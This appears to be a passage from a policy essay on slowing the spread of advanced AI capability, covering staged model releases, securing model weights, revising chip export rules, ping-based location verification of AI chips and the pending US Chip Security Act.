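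### Staged access to the strongest models

A developer can also control a service by giving a new model to selected users first and everyone else later. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use for disinformation. It announced the model in February and released larger versions in steps, ending with the largest in November. In August, six months after the announcement, two graduate students released their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train.

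Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 had a clearer benefit because the selected users were defenders with specific problems to fix. They got a head start of about five months, almost as long as GPT-2's.

A developer can't extend this head start much beyond the time its competitors need to catch up, but it can use the time better by choosing the right early users. Small organisations that run vulnerable software but don't get early access have to wait for others to fix it, and they face the same attackers once the ability spreads. Staged access is voluntary, so a competitor that skips it can also cut the head start short.

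### Protecting weights from theft

Theft would remove even that delay, because the thief would get the model on the day of the break-in. In the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking to bribing staff, and proposed five levels of security against them. Only the highest level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and the researchers judged that reaching it would take years of further work.

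One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A 1.1-terabyte model contains 8.8 × 10¹² bits. At one megabit a second instead of one gigabit, copying it takes

8.8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8.8 million seconds, or 102 days.

Customers would barely notice, because text answers are tiny compared with the model. But if a thief can send parts of the model from 100 servers at once, each with its own one-megabit limit, the theft takes one day. So the limit has to apply to the whole system, and somebody has to notice the unusual traffic.

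Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of a security standard for its stronger models. The standard is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattacks since August 2025. None of these measures has been publicly tested against a determined state. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that they work, because a successful spy would keep the theft secret.

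Since a patient adversary can wait for an open-weight equivalent, security is most valuable for a model that is far ahead of anything public.

### Revising rules and watching prices

Controls become less effective as adversaries adapt, so governments have to renew them. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* concludes that steering locks "checked rather than halted" the rise in vehicle theft. A second wave of devices followed in the 1980s and 1990s. The most important was the electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. Farrell and Brown (2015) report that in Australia and Canada, car theft fell earlier in the regions that introduced immobilisers earlier, which makes a general decline in crime a less likely explanation for the fall.

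Chips need much faster revisions than cars. If adversaries take *w* months to get around a rule and regulators take another *g* months to close the gap, the rule works as intended for a share of the time equal to

w ÷ (w + g).

Regulators acted 18 months after the October 2023 rule, but Nvidia was taking orders for the H20 after about 3.5 months, or 19% of that time. If regulators had revised the rule every six months, the share would have been 58%. These figures understate what the rule achieved, because the H20 had 85% less computing power than the H100. But frequent revisions prevent manufacturers from planning, since a chip takes years to design. The 18-month minimum in the AI Overwatch Act would at least give Congress a date for reconsidering the ban, though chip designers have responded to past rules much sooner.

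Regulators can revise a control sooner if they spot adaptation early, and prices often reveal it before an investigation does. In drug markets, changes in purity can reveal it. For AI chips, a useful measure would be the rental price in China divided by the price elsewhere, since a worldwide shortage would raise both. If the ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.1, Chinese companies would probably have found a new source of chips, legal or not, or have less need for one.

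China's low rental prices in September 2024 were a warning of this kind, but the US government took another 26 months to tighten its rules on transit countries and rentals. Comparing two countries' trade records, as Juniewicz did, could provide another. Smugglers can distort those records by mislabelling their goods, so officials need several such measures.

### Checking where chips are

Location verification is meant to detect smuggling directly, by checking whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who, with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared five kinds of method: inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory-tracking software, and automatic geolocation. They found that only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation were verifiable,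 accurate, secure and repeatable enough.

A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there, so a reply within five milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

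The smuggler could still cheat by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and using it on a computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which building it is in. It also can't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Customer checks address that problem, and location checks would still catch chips that have left the country.

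Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Pings would also help against the kind of deception alleged in the Super Micro case, where staff allegedly counted dummy servers as real ones, because a dummy can't respond to a ping. But nobody knows how much smuggling the checks would deter, and Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up.

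Industry and supporters disagree about whether the checks are ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap. Dorsey writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated one on H100s.

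Nvidia has since weakened the case that chips' locations can't be tracked. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no start date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software locates chips using signal delays and data from the servers, and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about a fifth as many as the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in two years.

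### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts. As of 4 December it was not law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 lawmakers dropped a similar chip measure from the bill.

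The Act may also require less than its supporters hope. Besides pings, it would let the Commerce Department accept facility inspections, companies' own attestations, or inventory monitoring, which CSET considers insecure. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that the March version calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced, and gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline, checks might not begin until December 2027. The March wording applies to chips when somebody exports or transfers them, so most chips already in Chinese data centres would stay untracked.

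| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | In force since 19 November; data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 | None yet |
| Nvidia's demand for customer lists | In use, according to press reports | None yet |
| Nvidia's location software for foreign neoclouds | Announced, no start date | Runs on over 100,000 chips; effect on smuggling unknown |
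| Location checks required by law | Proposed | Demonstrations and simulations |
| Ban on Blackwell-class sales to China; limits on servicing chipmaking machines | Proposed | Earlier equipment controls slowed China's chipmakers |
| Staged access to the strongest models | In use, voluntary | Five to six months' head start in two cases |
| Protection of weights from theft | In use; an EU legal duty for the most capable models | No public test against a state |

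### Rules and enforcement

Someone has to follow up the leads that location checks produce. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers for credible information about chip smuggling (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), but the House still had to approve it.

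No study of precursor controls has separated the effect of new rules from the effect of enforcement, so the research offers little guidance on how to divide money between them. Both company closures worked, which may be because closing a company is almost by definition enforcement. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing regions with the same rule but different inspection rates. Until they do, a government that copies another's successful rule without matching its enforcement can't expect the same result.

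### What durable controls cost

The features that make a control last also tend to make it more burdensome. A control that covers every close substitute affects more lawful buyers, and monitoring a service requires collecting information about its users. Neoclouds, for example, now have to show Nvidia who their customers are before they get any chips. Honest providers lose some privacy and possibly some business, while Nvidia, which decides who gets scarce chips, learns a great deal about the market.

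Pings reveal much less, only a chip's rough location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* nevertheless argues that location features would give attackers a new way into important systems. Any added software carries this risk, but it should be much smaller for a feature that only answers a timed message than for one that could switch a chip off. Suspicion can reduce sales even if a chip has no flaw. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegations.

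The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, expects location checks to increase exports overall, because officials could approve more sales if they could see where the chips went. That is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, but it doesn't help companies that lose the Chinese market. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Nvidia has told investors to expect none, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

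Losses like these give companies a reason to lobby against the controls. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against the chip measure that Congress dropped in 2025. Lobbying or trade negotiations have ended some controls before adversaries had fully replaced what they lost. Washington withdrew its 2025 restrictions on chip-design software and the H20 within months, then decided to allow sales of the H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the H200 decision helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without weakening China's drive to make its own chips.

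Putting a control into law protects it from a quick reversal by the administration. The AI Overwatch Act would do that for Blackwell-class chips and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. But a technical limit written into law is harder to update when a manufacturer designs around it. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the ban into law and letting the Commerce Department tighten, but not loosen, the technical limits without a new vote.
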